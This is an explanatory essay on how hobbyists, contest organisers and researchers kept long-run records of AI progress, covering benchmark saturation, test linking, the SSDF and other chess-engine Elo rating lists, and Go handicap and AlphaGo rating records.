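# Early efforts to track long-run AI progress across changing tasks

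## Why is it hard to keep one record of AI progress?

A record of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a series of dated test results that shows how well computer systems did some kind of work and how quickly they improved. Between 1984 and 2019, chess hobbyists, contest organisers, forecasters and policy groups all tried to keep such records going for years. This was difficult because researchers kept replacing the tests. They would lose interest in a test, or improve their systems until it could no longer distinguish between them, and then move on to a harder one whose scores meant something different.

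Governments have often judged the state of AI from single tests. *Measuring AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, gives examples including MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) and the self-driving car contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. CSET proposed that the US government monitor AI continuously instead of testing it now and then. But a continuous record has to keep going when its tests are replaced.

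### Terms

A *task* is a kind of work that people ask a system to do, such as labelling photographs. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as 50,000 photographs and a rule that counts each label as right or wrong. The *metric* is the resulting quantity, such as the error rate, the percentage of photographs labelled wrongly. A task usually has several benchmarks, and a benchmark can have several metrics. Usage varies. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) calls tasks "problems", and its "metrics" usually include the test data.

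The *state of the art* is the best published score on a benchmark at a given date. If the lowest published error rate on a set of photographs is 5 percent on 1 June, then the state of the art on that date is 5 percent, even if the average system does much worse. A curve of the state of the art can only improve or stay flat. A flat stretch may mean that nobody could do better or that nobody tried.

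A *human baseline* is a measured human score used as a reference point, and it can be uncertain. Claude Shannon produced an early one in a 1951 experiment on how well people predict English text. Eckersley and Nasser give his result as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character (fewer bits mean better prediction) and add that later estimates lie near the top of that range or, for some texts, much higher.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems, as when the top five all score between 98.8 and 99.1 percent. Their order then depends largely on chance. On a test of 400 questions, the usual formula for sampling error gives an uncertainty of about 1.6 points on the difference between a system at 95 percent and one at 94, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) apply a more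 cautious version of this formula to the best and fifth-best scores on 60 language-model benchmarks. They find that nearly half are saturated, and that older benchmarks are saturated more often. When the top systems score alike but still far from the ceiling, they call this stagnation, because a new kind of system may yet pull ahead. However, their index treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the benchmarks they count as saturated may only be stagnant. They also distinguish saturation from human-level performance, since a benchmark can still separate systems that have all passed the human baseline.

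A *discontinued task* is a task or benchmark for which nobody collects new results any more, such as the annual ImageNet contest in photograph labelling, which ended in 2017. Saturation is one cause, but a benchmark that still has room for improvement may also be replaced by a successor or neglected. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that benchmarks steer research as well as measure it. So when a field drops a benchmark, some of the research effort probably moves elsewhere, and the last score shows only how far systems had got by then.

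### Two tests and a gap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score on test A rises from 70 to 95 in five years. Researchers then drop A, and a year later the best score on a new test, B, is 40. We can't tell from these scores whether systems improved in that year, because B may be much harder than A. The system that scored 95 on A might have scored 20, 40 or 60 on B, which would mean progress, no change or decline, respectively. If no system took both tests and nothing else connects them, no statistical treatment of the scores can show which of these happened.

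According to *Equating and linking tests*, a help page for the test-analysis program Winsteps, two tests can be linked only if they share some items, some test takers or similar content, or if the groups who took them have the same spread of ability. School testers can get such groups by splitting a large group of pupils at random and giving each half a different test, but AI has no such population to split. If no system took both tests A and B, they can still be linked through a third test, C, when some systems took A and C and others took B and C. This chain still depends on systems that took two tests.

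Now suppose that someone runs the old champion on B and it scores 30. The new champion, with 40, is ahead by 10 points, so there was progress, at least on the work that B covers. But how does a gain of 10 points on B compare with the 5 points a year that systems had been gaining on A? The shared system fixes a point of contact, 95 on A against 30 on B, and leaves open how much one point on B is worth in points on A. To estimate that, someone has to run another system on both tests. Here are two results that an older system, with 85 on A, might produce:

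| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older system's score on B | 10 | 25 |
| Old champion's score on B | 30 | 30 |
| Worth of one B point in A points | 0.5 | 2 |
| New champion's lead in A points | 5 | 20 |
| Same lead in years, at the old pace | 1 | 4 |

One B point is worth *k* A points, where *k* is the gap between the two older systems on A divided by their gap on B. This makes *k* 10/20 in Case 1 and 10/5 in Case 2, and a B score converts to A = 95 + *k*(B − 30). The two champions have the same scores in both cases, but the year between them comes out as one year's worth of progress in Case 1 and four years' worth in Case 2. The new champion's converted score in Case 2 is 115 on a test that stops at 100, so it is a position on an extended scale and not a score that any system could get.

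The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) uses temperature scales to explain how testers connect school examinations. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but that alone is not enough to convert 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Adding the boiling points, 100 and 212, shows that each Celsius degree equals 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees. The linear method for school tests likewise matches two quantities, the mean of the scores and their spread.

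Modern attempts to join AI benchmarks also need enough shared results to solve for the unknowns. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of system *m* on benchmark *b* as σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)). Here C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each new benchmark adds two unknowns, D and α, but one shared system of known ability gives only one equation. Ho and colleagues therefore leave out systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are still arbitrary, so they set both by picking one benchmark as the standard.

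Because of the S-shape, a system that has taken both an old test and a new one helps link the two only if it scores somewhere in the middle of both. But researchers tend to change tests when the best systems are near the top of the old one, and they tend to pick a new one on which older systems score close to zero. The link is therefore weakest when researchers change tests, which is when a long record most depends on it.

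Progress is also hard to measure within a single test. The rise from 70 to 95 looks like a steady 5 points a year, but the points may not be equal in size. Going from 70 to 75 removes a sixth of the errors, while going from 90 to 95 removes half. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, recounts the standard distinction between an ordinal scale, which only ranks, and an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who released their intelligence test in 1905, conceded that it produced a ranking but treated it as a measure because practice required one. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that if AI benchmark scores only rank systems, they cannot show how fast AI is improving or whether it is speeding up. That seems right, but the early records can still show which of two systems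 was better on a test and when a system first passed a given mark, which is much of what people wanted to know.

School testing also shows how quickly a good link between tests can become outdated. In the Anchor Test Study of 1972 and 1973, researchers on a million-dollar US government contract linked eight reading tests by having 21 groups of about 5,000 pupils take two tests each. The National Research Council reports that the links were reasonably accurate but obsolete by the time they were released, mainly because the tests had changed. Links also become less accurate when teachers prepare pupils for one test and not the other, and AI developers could cause the same problem by tuning their systems to a popular benchmark. Some links are meaningless from the start. The *Executive Summary* of the council's report gives the extreme case of a reading test and a mathematics test, where anyone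 could calculate a conversion but it would mean nothing. The council's committee concluded that a single scale for all US state and commercial school tests was not feasible.

AI record keepers have one advantage over schools: they can give a stored program a new test years later, in exactly its old state. A pupil gets tired, and may learn something from the first test that helps on the second. Record keepers did not always use this advantage. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs, changed its questions every year, and Eckersley and Nasser suggested that the organisers also put each year's questions to the most successful earlier entrants.

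### Five ways around the gap

Early record keepers dealt with a change of test in five main ways. In games, one way was to have new programs play older ones with known ratings. Chess lists did this with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them.

Others kept a fixed set of problems and ran both old and new programs on it, ideally on the same computer. This allows a direct comparison if the old programs still run and the problems aren't too easy for the new programs or too hard for the old ones.

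A more modest approach was to plot separate curves side by side without converting their units. Eckersley and Nasser did this in one chart for two editions of VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs.

Human performance offered a common reference across tests, because record keepers could report how far systems scored above or below people on each one. The comparison depends on which people took the test and under what conditions, and it loses much of its use once systems score well above people.

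The last approach expressed gains as equivalent computing power, which is how many times faster a computer would have to be for the old program to match the new one. A gain of "eight times faster" has the same unit for chess as for factoring numbers, though it measures the computing power needed to reach a result and not the value of that result.

### Who kept records, and for whom

- 1984, hobbyists. Göran Grottling, a Swedish journalist and tester of chess computers, started the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Göran Grottling*. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) still drew on the pool, by then 162,991 games by 435 computers.
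- 2010, competition organisers. The ImageNet contest began and gave vision researchers a yearly comparison on shared photographs.
- 2013, AI forecasters. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected past improvements in algorithms for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with an eye to how algorithms might develop after the arrival of human-level AI.
- 2014, competition organisers. The Loebner Prize began to give its entrants a standard set of questions and to score the answers.
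- By 2017, individual researchers. Rodrigo Benenson was collating results in computer vision and Gabriel Synnaeve in speech recognition.
- 2017, a policy group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation, launched its AI Progress Measurement project because, as EFF explained, no good single place existed to find the state of the art, and it wanted to know which kinds of AI called for legal and political attention.
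- 2017 to 2019, academics writing for policymakers, journalists and executives as well as researchers. The AI Index began with Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), which combined measures of performance with counts of activity such as conference attendance and investment, and its 2019 edition tracked three times as many data sets as the one before.

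## How did chess rating lists keep a single scale for forty years?

Chess programs are tested by playing opponents, and the Swedish association SSDF used shared opponents to keep its ratings connected from 1984 to the end of 2023. Its leader in 1984 was the Novag Super Constellation, a table-top chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, and its last leader was Lc0, a neural-network program that ran on a graphics card. The two never played each other, but SSDF rated both on the same scale.

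### The Elo formula

SSDF took its basic formulas from the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating R<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50 percent. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent can expect 64 percent, and one rated 400 points higher can expect 91 percent. These expected scores follow an S-shaped curve called the logistic. Elo (1978) discussed it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* as one of several possible bases for ratings.

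Testers use the formula in reverse, to get a rating difference from a score. If A scores a share *p* of the points against B, then

R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub> = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(p / (1 − p))

Suppose A scores 75 percent against B. The odds are 3 to 1, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 3 is about 191, so A is about 191 points above B. If B also scores 75 percent against C, then B is about 191 points above C, which places A about 382 points above C even though A and C have never met. The odds multiply along the chain, so the formula predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a score of 90 percent.

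This multiplication is an assumption about chess. If A and C played and A scored only 80 percent, their direct result would put them 241 points apart instead of 382. Testers can check a short chain by having the programs at its two ends play each other, but this isn't useful for a chain that spans decades, because the newest program would win every game.

### How SSDF built its list

SSDF described its methods in a set of questions and answers from 1995. Members ran the matches at home on their own computers, at the tournament speed of 40 moves in two hours. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had contributed between 1 and 5,770 games each, and the busiest tester that year usually played three games at once on six computers. The manager of the list phoned the regular testers every few weeks to collect results and plan the next matches. SSDF accepted results only from members and refused tests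 by anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. It relied mostly on trust, but testers had to keep written records. Several people usually tested the same program, so an odd set of results would stand out.

The standard match was 20 games. SSDF tried to give each new program a variety of opponents, including old ones, partly to guard against tuning. Programmers supplied their programs with libraries of opening moves, and some tuned these to beat the main competitors. A programmer was unlikely to have prepared for every old machine that SSDF members still owned.

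SSDF also had a rule of thumb that matches between opponents more than 400 points apart were meaningless, because the result was too predictable to provide much information about either rating. Testers didn't always follow it. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) includes a match in which Komodo 9.1 beat Chess Tiger 2007, rated 535 points lower, by 31 to 0, a score that on its own corresponds to an infinite rating difference.

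SSDF kept old machines in its rating calculation after dropping them from the printed list. At the start of 1995 it had results from 41,088 games by 136 computers, but the printed list showed only 59. SSDF had removed 68 old machines to save space, and nine others had not reached the minimum of 100 games. It still used every game in the calculation, which preserved the old links between machines and made the list more stable. Sandin (2023) posted the last list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, to a chess forum. By then the pool had grown to 164,540 games by 440 computers.

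SSDF's software calculated a computer's rating by applying Elo's formula to the average rating of its opponents and the share of points it had scored. On that last list, Lc0 had scored 63 percent against opponents with an average rating of 3493. The formula puts Lc0 92 points above that average, at 3585, and the printed rating was 3586. Since the opponents' ratings depend on their own results, a change in one rating affects many others.

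A rating difference estimated from a single chain of opponents is only rough. In the 2019 results, Stockfish 9 beat Komodo 9.1 by 34 points to 8, which corresponds to a rating difference of 251. Komodo 9.1 beat Naum 4, running on a much older PC, by 80 to 8, which corresponds to 400. Adding these differences would put Stockfish 651 rating points above Naum. The list gave a difference of 498, based also on Stockfish's matches with 15 other opponents and on results from the rest of the pool.

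Predictions across larger rating gaps cannot be tested with a match. The same list rates Stockfish 9 at 3494 and the Super Constellation at 1636, and according to the formula, the old machine would score about one point in 44,000 games. The 1,858-point difference therefore summarises many small steps between neighbouring programs.

### How exact the ratings were

SSDF printed a margin of error with each rating. An entry of 2440 with margins of +54 and −49 meant that the true rating had a 95 percent probability of lying between 2391 and 2494. On a list of 60 computers, the true ratings of about three would fall outside their margins, with no way to tell which three. SSDF warned that two equally strong machines could finish one 40-game match at 28–12 and the next at 12–28. It told readers to attach no significance to differences of 10 to 20 points.

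SSDF's own example of an inaccurate rating was that of the Mephisto Polgar, a chess computer that entered the list in 1989 at 2057 ± 57 after 94 games. By 1995 it had played 1,693 games and its rating was 1973 ± 17, which was 84 points lower and outside the original range. SSDF concluded that this was one of the few errors it expected. But the drop may mostly reflect a change to the whole list, which SSDF lowered by about 70 points in 1989, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page. If it did so after publishing Polgar's first rating, only about 14 points of the drop remain, well within the margin of error.

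The error margins were probably a little too narrow, because SSDF counted games that exactly repeated an earlier game between the same two programs. SSDF argued that a program was as likely to repeat a win as a loss, so the repeats wouldn't favour either side. But they still increased the number of games without adding any information.

Some readers complained that new computers entered the list too high and then sank. SSDF looked at 28 programs that had joined since the autumn of 1991 and found that half had risen and half had fallen. Most of those that fell had started with high ratings, which SSDF put down to pure chance. But such falls are to be expected when measurements are noisy, because a program whose first results put it near the top has probably been lucky as well as strong. This affects any record that tracks the top-rated program, since it picks out the luckiest of the strong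 programs. In May 2023, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* reported that a new version of Lc0 had become the first program on the list to pass 3600, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games. By December it had played 600 games and its rating had fallen to 3586.

SSDF also noticed that the list seemed to be "squeezed" as more games came in, with the top and bottom moving closer together. It suspected a flaw in Elo's system, but the cause may have been its own practice of calculating ratings from the average rating of a program's opponents. A program that plays half its games against equals and half against opponents 400 points weaker should score 50 percent and 91 percent respectively, or 70 percent overall. Its average opponent is 200 points weaker, but a 70 percent score puts it only 151 points above that average, so its calculated rating is 49 points too low. A weak program that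 splits its games between equals and opponents 400 points stronger is rated 49 points too high. As programs met a wider range of opponents, such errors would have pulled both ends of the list towards the middle.

### Why the list needed games against people

The formula uses only differences between ratings. If SSDF had added 500 points to every computer on its list, every prediction would have stayed the same. Games between computers could therefore show that one machine was 200 points better than another, but not whether either would beat a good club player.

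To set the level of the list, SSDF members arranged several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments. SSDF then moved the whole list up or down to fit those results on the Swedish rating scale for human players. That scale was a local convention. In 1995 SSDF estimated that US ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones for the same strength, and a later version of its answers put the gap at about 50.

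The association adjusted its ratings many times, always downward. The Chessprogramming wiki records cuts of 49 and 23 points around 1985, three smaller ones from 1986 to 1988, and the cut of about 70 in 1989. These add up to more than 180 points in about five years. The last correction came in August 2000, when SSDF took 100 points off every rating because the top of the list was too high compared with human players.

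Cutting every rating by 100 points left the differences between programs unchanged, so it preserved the record of progress. But anyone who combines printed ratings from 1999 with ratings from 2001 has to subtract 100 from the earlier ones first. Apart from the cut, ratings moved little. The Polgar machine, for example, was rated 1973 in 1995 and 1874 in 2019, one point above what the cut alone would have produced.

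By 1995 SSDF was already struggling to renew the link to human ratings, because the programs had become so strong that meaningful games against people were difficult to arrange. By 2023 the leading program's rating was about 700 points above the highest any person has reached, so its position relative to people depended on old games against people and the long chain of computer matches since then.

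### Did computer-only games exaggerate the differences?

Some chess programmers and hobbyists thought that changing every rating by the same amount could not fix the list. In May 2000, shortly before the last cut, Tomic argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that SSDF's ratings were too high for the best programs and too low for the worst. The programs had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and prepared openings, and the same weakness in long-term strategy. A program that was slightly better at what they all did well therefore beat the others heavily. The same improvement would matter less against people, who differ from one another in many more ways.

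Tomic illustrated this with distances. A program that improves by one unit twice in the same skill ends up two units ahead, but only about 1.4 units ahead if the improvements are in different skills, at right angles to each other. So on average, players who vary in more ways end up closer together. The analogy does not show how large the effect is in chess. Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in the formula with a smaller number, perhaps 200 to 300, and using games against people to find the right one. With 250, the two-step chain in the example above would put A about 239 points above C instead of 382.

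There were some human games to test this on. Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analysed 168 games from the late 1990s and 2000 between rated people and programs running on fast PCs. The programs won 78, drew 60 and lost 30, which is 64.3 percent, against opponents with an average rating of 2419. Koroljow calculated that a single program rated 2542 would have achieved this, with a 95 percent range of 2504 to 2579. (SSDF's method of averaging the opponents would have given 2521.)

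These games support the cut made in 2000. Single-processor versions of the programs in the sample, such as Hiarcs 6 and Fritz 6, are rated from about 2410 to 2610 on the 2019 list. Before the cut, they would have been rated roughly 2510 to 2710, and the middle of that range is above Koroljow's rating. The sample also included multi-processor machines faster than any SSDF was using, which should have done even better.

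But the combined score tests only the level of the list, while Tomic's main complaint was about its spread. Testing the spread would require separate results against people for the weaker and stronger programs. If the weaker ones did better than their ratings predicted and the stronger ones did worse, Tomic was right. Koroljow assumed in turn that the programs' true ratings were spread over 0, 200 or 400 points, and the range for their average hardly changed, so the combined score fits any of these spreads about equally well.

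A later analysis gives Tomic some indirect support. The statistician Jeff Sonas studied tournaments between programs and people, and found that the strongest programs did worse than expected against much weaker opponents and better than expected against people rated above 2600. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas (2003) describes how the program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, although its opponents in one were 120 points weaker on average. Its performance rating was therefore 2740 in one and 2620 in the other. Ten games are too few to prove much, but the broader pattern is what would appear if rating differences overstated real differences in strength.

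The human scale may be partly at fault. In a report for FIDE, the world chess federation, Sonas (2024) found that human ratings had also become "too spread out" (*Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*). Players rated well below 1400 were scoring better against opponents near 1400 than the formula predicted. These were recent games between fairly weak players, so they don't directly explain Shredder's results. But they show that human ratings can be stretched too, which makes them a questionable standard for judging how stretched computer ratings are.

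One participant in a 2020 forum discussion, *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, informally estimated that computer ratings between 2600 and 3500 were stretched by a factor of about 1.5. If so, the 900 points in that range are worth about 600 on the human scale. This would correspond to a factor of about 267 in place of 400, which is inside the range that Tomic had suggested. A constant stretch would not change the order of the programs, the dates on which one overtook another, or whether growth looked steady. The list is therefore more reliable as a record of timing than as a measure of how much better the programs became in human terms.

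### Rating a program together with its machine

Each entry on SSDF's list was a program on a particular machine. The same program could appear several times, and a faster computer gave it a higher rating. SSDF estimated that doubling the clock speed added about 70 points. It first found this with slow table-top machines in the mid-1980s and thought it still held for much stronger PC programs in 1995.

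The early machines that SSDF tested at two clock speeds broadly agree. These ratings come from the 2019 list of Sandin and Haworth, and the last column divides the gain by the number of doublings:

| Machine | Slower version | Faster version | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novag Constellation | 2 MHz, 1493 | 3.6 MHz, 1551 | 58 | 68 |
| Conchess Glasgow | 2 MHz, 1574 | 4 MHz, 1624 | 50 | 50 |
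| Fidelity Excellence | 3 MHz, 1664 | 4 MHz, 1707 | 43 | 104 |
| Conchess Plymate | 4 MHz, 1684 | 5.5 MHz, 1714 | 30 | 65 |
| Novag Expert | 4 MHz, 1694 | 16 MHz, 1814 | 120 | 60 |
| Mephisto MM 4 | 5 MHz, 1808 | 16 MHz, 1997 | 189 | 113 |
| Mephisto Polgar | 5 MHz, 1874 | 10 MHz, 1945 | 71 | 71 |

The average is 76 points. The individual figures vary a lot, but most of these ratings have margins of 20 to 60 points, so the variation doesn't show that some programs benefited more from speed than others. SSDF drew the same conclusion from its own comparisons.

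SSDF could not always test programs on equal hardware. In 1993 and 1994, about half of its PC testers had a slower processor and half had a faster one. Testing every program on both would have halved the number of games for each entry, so SSDF gave the faster machines to the programs it expected to be strongest. Readers had to correct for the faster processor's advantage, which SSDF put at 35 to 40 rating points, to compare the programs alone.

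The problem is clearest in 2008. At the end of 2007 the leader was Rybka 2.3.1, with 2935 points on a PC with a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor. A year later it was Deep Rybka 3, with 3238 points on a 2.4 GHz machine with four processor cores. The top rating had risen 303 points in a year, compared with an average of about 54. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, part of a research project on sudden jumps in technology, found that this was worth about four years of progress at the usual rate. It was the only notable break in the record from 1984 to 2018.

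SSDF had introduced a new program and new hardware at the same time, but their effects can be separated because it later ran the new program, Deep Rybka 3, on the old machine too. On the 2019 list, which draws on many more games, Rybka 2.3.1 is rated 2922 on the Athlon, while Deep Rybka 3 is rated 3071 on the Athlon and 3194 on the four-core machine. The new program therefore gained 149 points on the old hardware, and the new hardware added another 123. This split is approximate, because the middle rating has a margin of about 35 points. The hardware gain agrees well with a different calculation that AI Impacts quotes from Grace, in which the average program on the list gained 120 points when the hardware changed. Separating the two effects over the whole history of chess takes more than one such comparison.

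### Other lists, and how they stand in 2026

Two more volunteer lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), began in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Their testers play much faster games than SSDF's testers do and have collected far more games.

CCRL also deals with hardware differently. Under its testing conditions, programs in the main list get the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on a reference processor, an Intel i7-4770k. Each tester runs Stockfish 10 to measure their computer's speed, then adjusts the time to match. A rise on this list therefore comes closer to measuring improvement in the program alone. Neither CCRL nor CEGT changed its hardware in 2008, yet both recorded a large jump when the new Rybka arrived. This is further evidence that software accounted for a good part of SSDF's jump.

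The lists don't share a scale. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Kaufman, a co-author of the program Dragon, observed that CCRL and CEGT roughly agree near 3500, but that CCRL rates programs at the level of strong amateurs about 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT does. Kaufman attributed this to the software that turns results into ratings, which is BayesElo for CCRL and Ordo for CEGT. The measured gap between a program of amateur strength and a top program therefore depends partly on the statistical method, even when the underlying games are similar.

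SSDF's list of 31 December 2023 was its last, although Sandin looked forward to more games in his commentary. By then the list could hardly separate the leading programs. First and ninth place were only 24 points apart, and each rating had a margin of error of 25 to 50 points. The newly tested Stockfish 16 had drawn its matches with both Lc0 and Dragon 20–20. This was much like saturation on a benchmark, although a rating scale has no maximum.

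CEGT has the same difficulty despite having far more data. Its main list passed two million games in October 2025 (Schüle, 2025) and had reached 2,138,734 by April 2026. In March 2026, the programs in fourth and eighteenth place were also 24 points apart, at 3612 and 3588, each with an error margin of 11 points. Another CEGT list, for faster games, had stopped at 4.19 million games by 3,357 programs because it had no administrator.

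CCRL was still active in September 2026, when Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, thanked six current testers and advised readers to consult other lists too. Besides ordinary chess, CCRL rates programs at variants with shuffled starting positions. One of its testers had recently restarted the list for one of these, Chess324, from scratch and was about to restart another, so ratings on the new lists do not continue the old ones. Stockfish 18 was rated 3829 on the restarted list, 4093 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, and 3612 on CEGT's February list for ordinary chess on one processor.

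## How was the strength of Go programs recorded?

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. A weaker player can place extra stones before the game begins, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap between the two players. Record keepers could therefore compare programs with people even when the people were far stronger.

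### Ranks, stones and Elo points

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Each rank is worth one handicap stone, so a 3 dan gives a 2 kyu four stones. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps, and the whole range spans two or three stones, according to Encyclopedia.pub. By tradition, a new professional is about as strong as an amateur 7 dan, according to *Elo Win Probability Calculator*.

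Ranks can be converted to winning chances. KGS's *Rating System Math* explains how KGS, an online Go server, does this. If A and B play without a handicap, A's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>k(Rank<sub>B</sub> − Rank<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

This formula is the Elo curve with ranks in place of points, and *k* sets how strongly a difference in rank affects the chance of winning. The formula lowers the stronger player's rank by one for each handicap stone. On one estimate, a difference of one rank on KGS equals about 230 Elo points, which gives the stronger player a 79 percent chance of winning and makes *k* about 1.3.

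The conversion is approximate. KGS varies *k* with the players' strength and says that large handicaps probably don't add up linearly. Its rating system ignores games with more than six handicap stones. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* calls the conversions used by the American and European Go associations very unrealistic.

### Handicap games from 1991 to 2015

Some early records consisted only of handicaps. In *The Computer Go Ladder*, an informal competition, programmers tracked how many stones each program could give the one ranked below it. The Ing Foundation in Taiwan compared programs with people. It held a yearly contest from 1985 to 2000 and offered the winning program a further prize for beating young players at a set handicap. These further prizes rose from 100,000 Taiwanese dollars at 17 stones to 40 million for an even match. Programs won at 17 stones in 1991, at 15 and 13 in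 1995, and at 11 in 1997, but lost every game at nine stones in the last three contests.

These results come from a list on computer-go.info, where Nick Wedd recorded games between people and programs. The programs' opponents were 5-dan amateurs in 1991, 12-year-olds of 3 dan in 1993, and youth champions aged nine and ten in 1995.

People could also learn a program's weaknesses. In 1995 HandTalk won with a 13-stone handicap against players of about 6 dan, which would place it near 8 kyu. But in 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu, gave HandTalk 17 stones and won, which would place it at 22 kyu or lower. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thought it mattered more that Gailly had spent many games looking for its weaknesses.

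Go programs changed after 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it, and spends more of them on moves that have done well so far. Because of the randomness, people found it harder to lure a program into the same blunder twice. These are some of the results on Wedd's list, all on the full board ("p" marks a professional rank):

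| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1991 | Goliath | Three 5-dan amateurs | 17 | Won 3–0 |
| Nov 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 | Won 2–1 |
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8p | 9 | Won |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 7 | Won |
| Nov 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4p | 6 | Won |
| Aug 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6p | 5 | Won |
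| Mar 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9p | 4 | Won |
| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9p | 4 | Won |
| Mar 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho, 9p | 3 | Lost |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2p | None | Won 5–0 |

Most rows record a single game, and the hardware varied widely. In 2008, MoGo used 3,200 processor cores and Crazy Stone used eight. Even so, the handicap fell by five stones in under four years and then stayed at four. Between March 2012 and AlphaGo's match, the list includes no full-board win over a professional at fewer than four stones.

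### KGS and CGOS

KGS ranked programs on the same scale as its human members. The first programs to hold low dan ranks there appeared in 2009, and Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, according to the article *Computer Go*. As in chess, someone had to fix the level of the scale, and KGS used human players to do it. KGS's *Anchors* explains that the server shifts all ranks together to keep the average rank of a chosen group of steady players constant. KGS used to publish their names, but the chosen players then began to play fewer rated games and save them for their best days, so it made the list secret. It also replaces members of the group who stop playing or suddenly improve.

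The Computer Go Server (CGOS) admits only programs. It began with the small 9×9 board and later added 19×19, with separate games and ratings for each. CGOS anchors its ratings to one program, GNU Go 3.7.10, whose rating is fixed at 1800. GNU Go does not improve or change how it plays, as a person might. But 1800 is an arbitrary number, so CGOS ratings cannot show how a program would do against people.

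The CGOS server was down from 2012 to 2015 and came back with different settings, as its operator Yamashita (2020) noted in *CGOS max rating graph*. On the 9×9 board, the points that White receives for moving second fell from 7.5 to 7, which made draws possible. On the 19×19 board, each program's time fell from 20 minutes to 15. The top ratings in Yamashita's graph rise slowly from 2006 to 2012. In 2016, soon after the gap, they jump on the 19×19 board but change much less on the 9×9 board.

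### How DeepMind rated AlphaGo

AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured its strength through a private tournament at the AI company DeepMind. Versions of AlphaGo played each other and five existing programs: Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. Each program had five seconds per move. The team used the program BayesElo to calculate Elo ratings from the results, and anchored the scale to the European champion Fan Hui's published rating at the time, 2908.

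Games against older programs gave a firm comparison between AlphaGo and earlier work. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against them. This result was too lopsided to measure the gap well, so the team also had AlphaGo give its opponents four handicap stones, and it still won 77 percent of these games against Crazy Stone. The comparison with human ranks was weaker. The team marked each older program's best KGS rank on its chart, but warned that the version on KGS might differ from the public one it had tested.

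The link depended on one person, Fan Hui. AlphaGo, now running on many machines, beat him 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. Eight wins in ten games correspond to a lead of about 240 points, which would put AlphaGo near 3150. A later chart in Google DeepMind (2017) showed this version at about 3100 and Crazy Stone at about 1900. These numbers are not directly comparable with CGOS ratings, which have a different zero and put a later Crazy Stone above 4000.

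AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in the second week of October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016. On 14 November, the professional Lian Xiao played DolBaram, another leading program. He gave it handicaps of four and five stones and won, then lost at six. Anyone following the public games that winter would have concluded that programs still needed at least four stones against a professional. A public list includes only the programs that their owners choose to connect to it.

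### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AlphaGo contained little innovation relative to earlier AI but "broke trends on Go performance". The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes this in arguing that AI may advance in sudden jumps.

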